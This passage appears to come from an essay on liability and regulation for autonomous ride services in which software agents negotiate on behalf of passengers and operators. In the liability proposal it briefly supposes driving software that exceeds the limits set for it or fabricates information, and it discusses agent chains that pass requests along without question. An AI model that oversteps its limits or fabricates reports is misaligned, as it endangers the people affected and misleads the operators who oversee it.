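It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it controls. If the passenger falsely reports a medical emergency, she should pay the penalty. The operator should answer for the limits it sets and for any deal that favours its fleet. The developer should answer for software that exceeds those limits or fabricates information. Someone harmed outside the vehicle shouldn't have to work out which of them was at fault. The operator should compensate that person first, then recover the money from whoever caused the harm.

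Long chains of delegation make this more important. Tomašev and colleagues warn that when each agent in a chain carries out whatever request it receives, a small misunderstanding can spread without anyone questioning it. In the service that Uber, Verne and Pony.ai run together, a passenger's request to hurry only if nobody else minds might reach the driving software as just an instruction to hurry.

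Most bad bargains will be too small for anyone to pursue. Nobody will sue over a ten-second delay, even if an operator imposes one on every passenger it carries. To detect this, a regulator would need records of what the operator's vehicles had offered and accepted, and for whose benefit.
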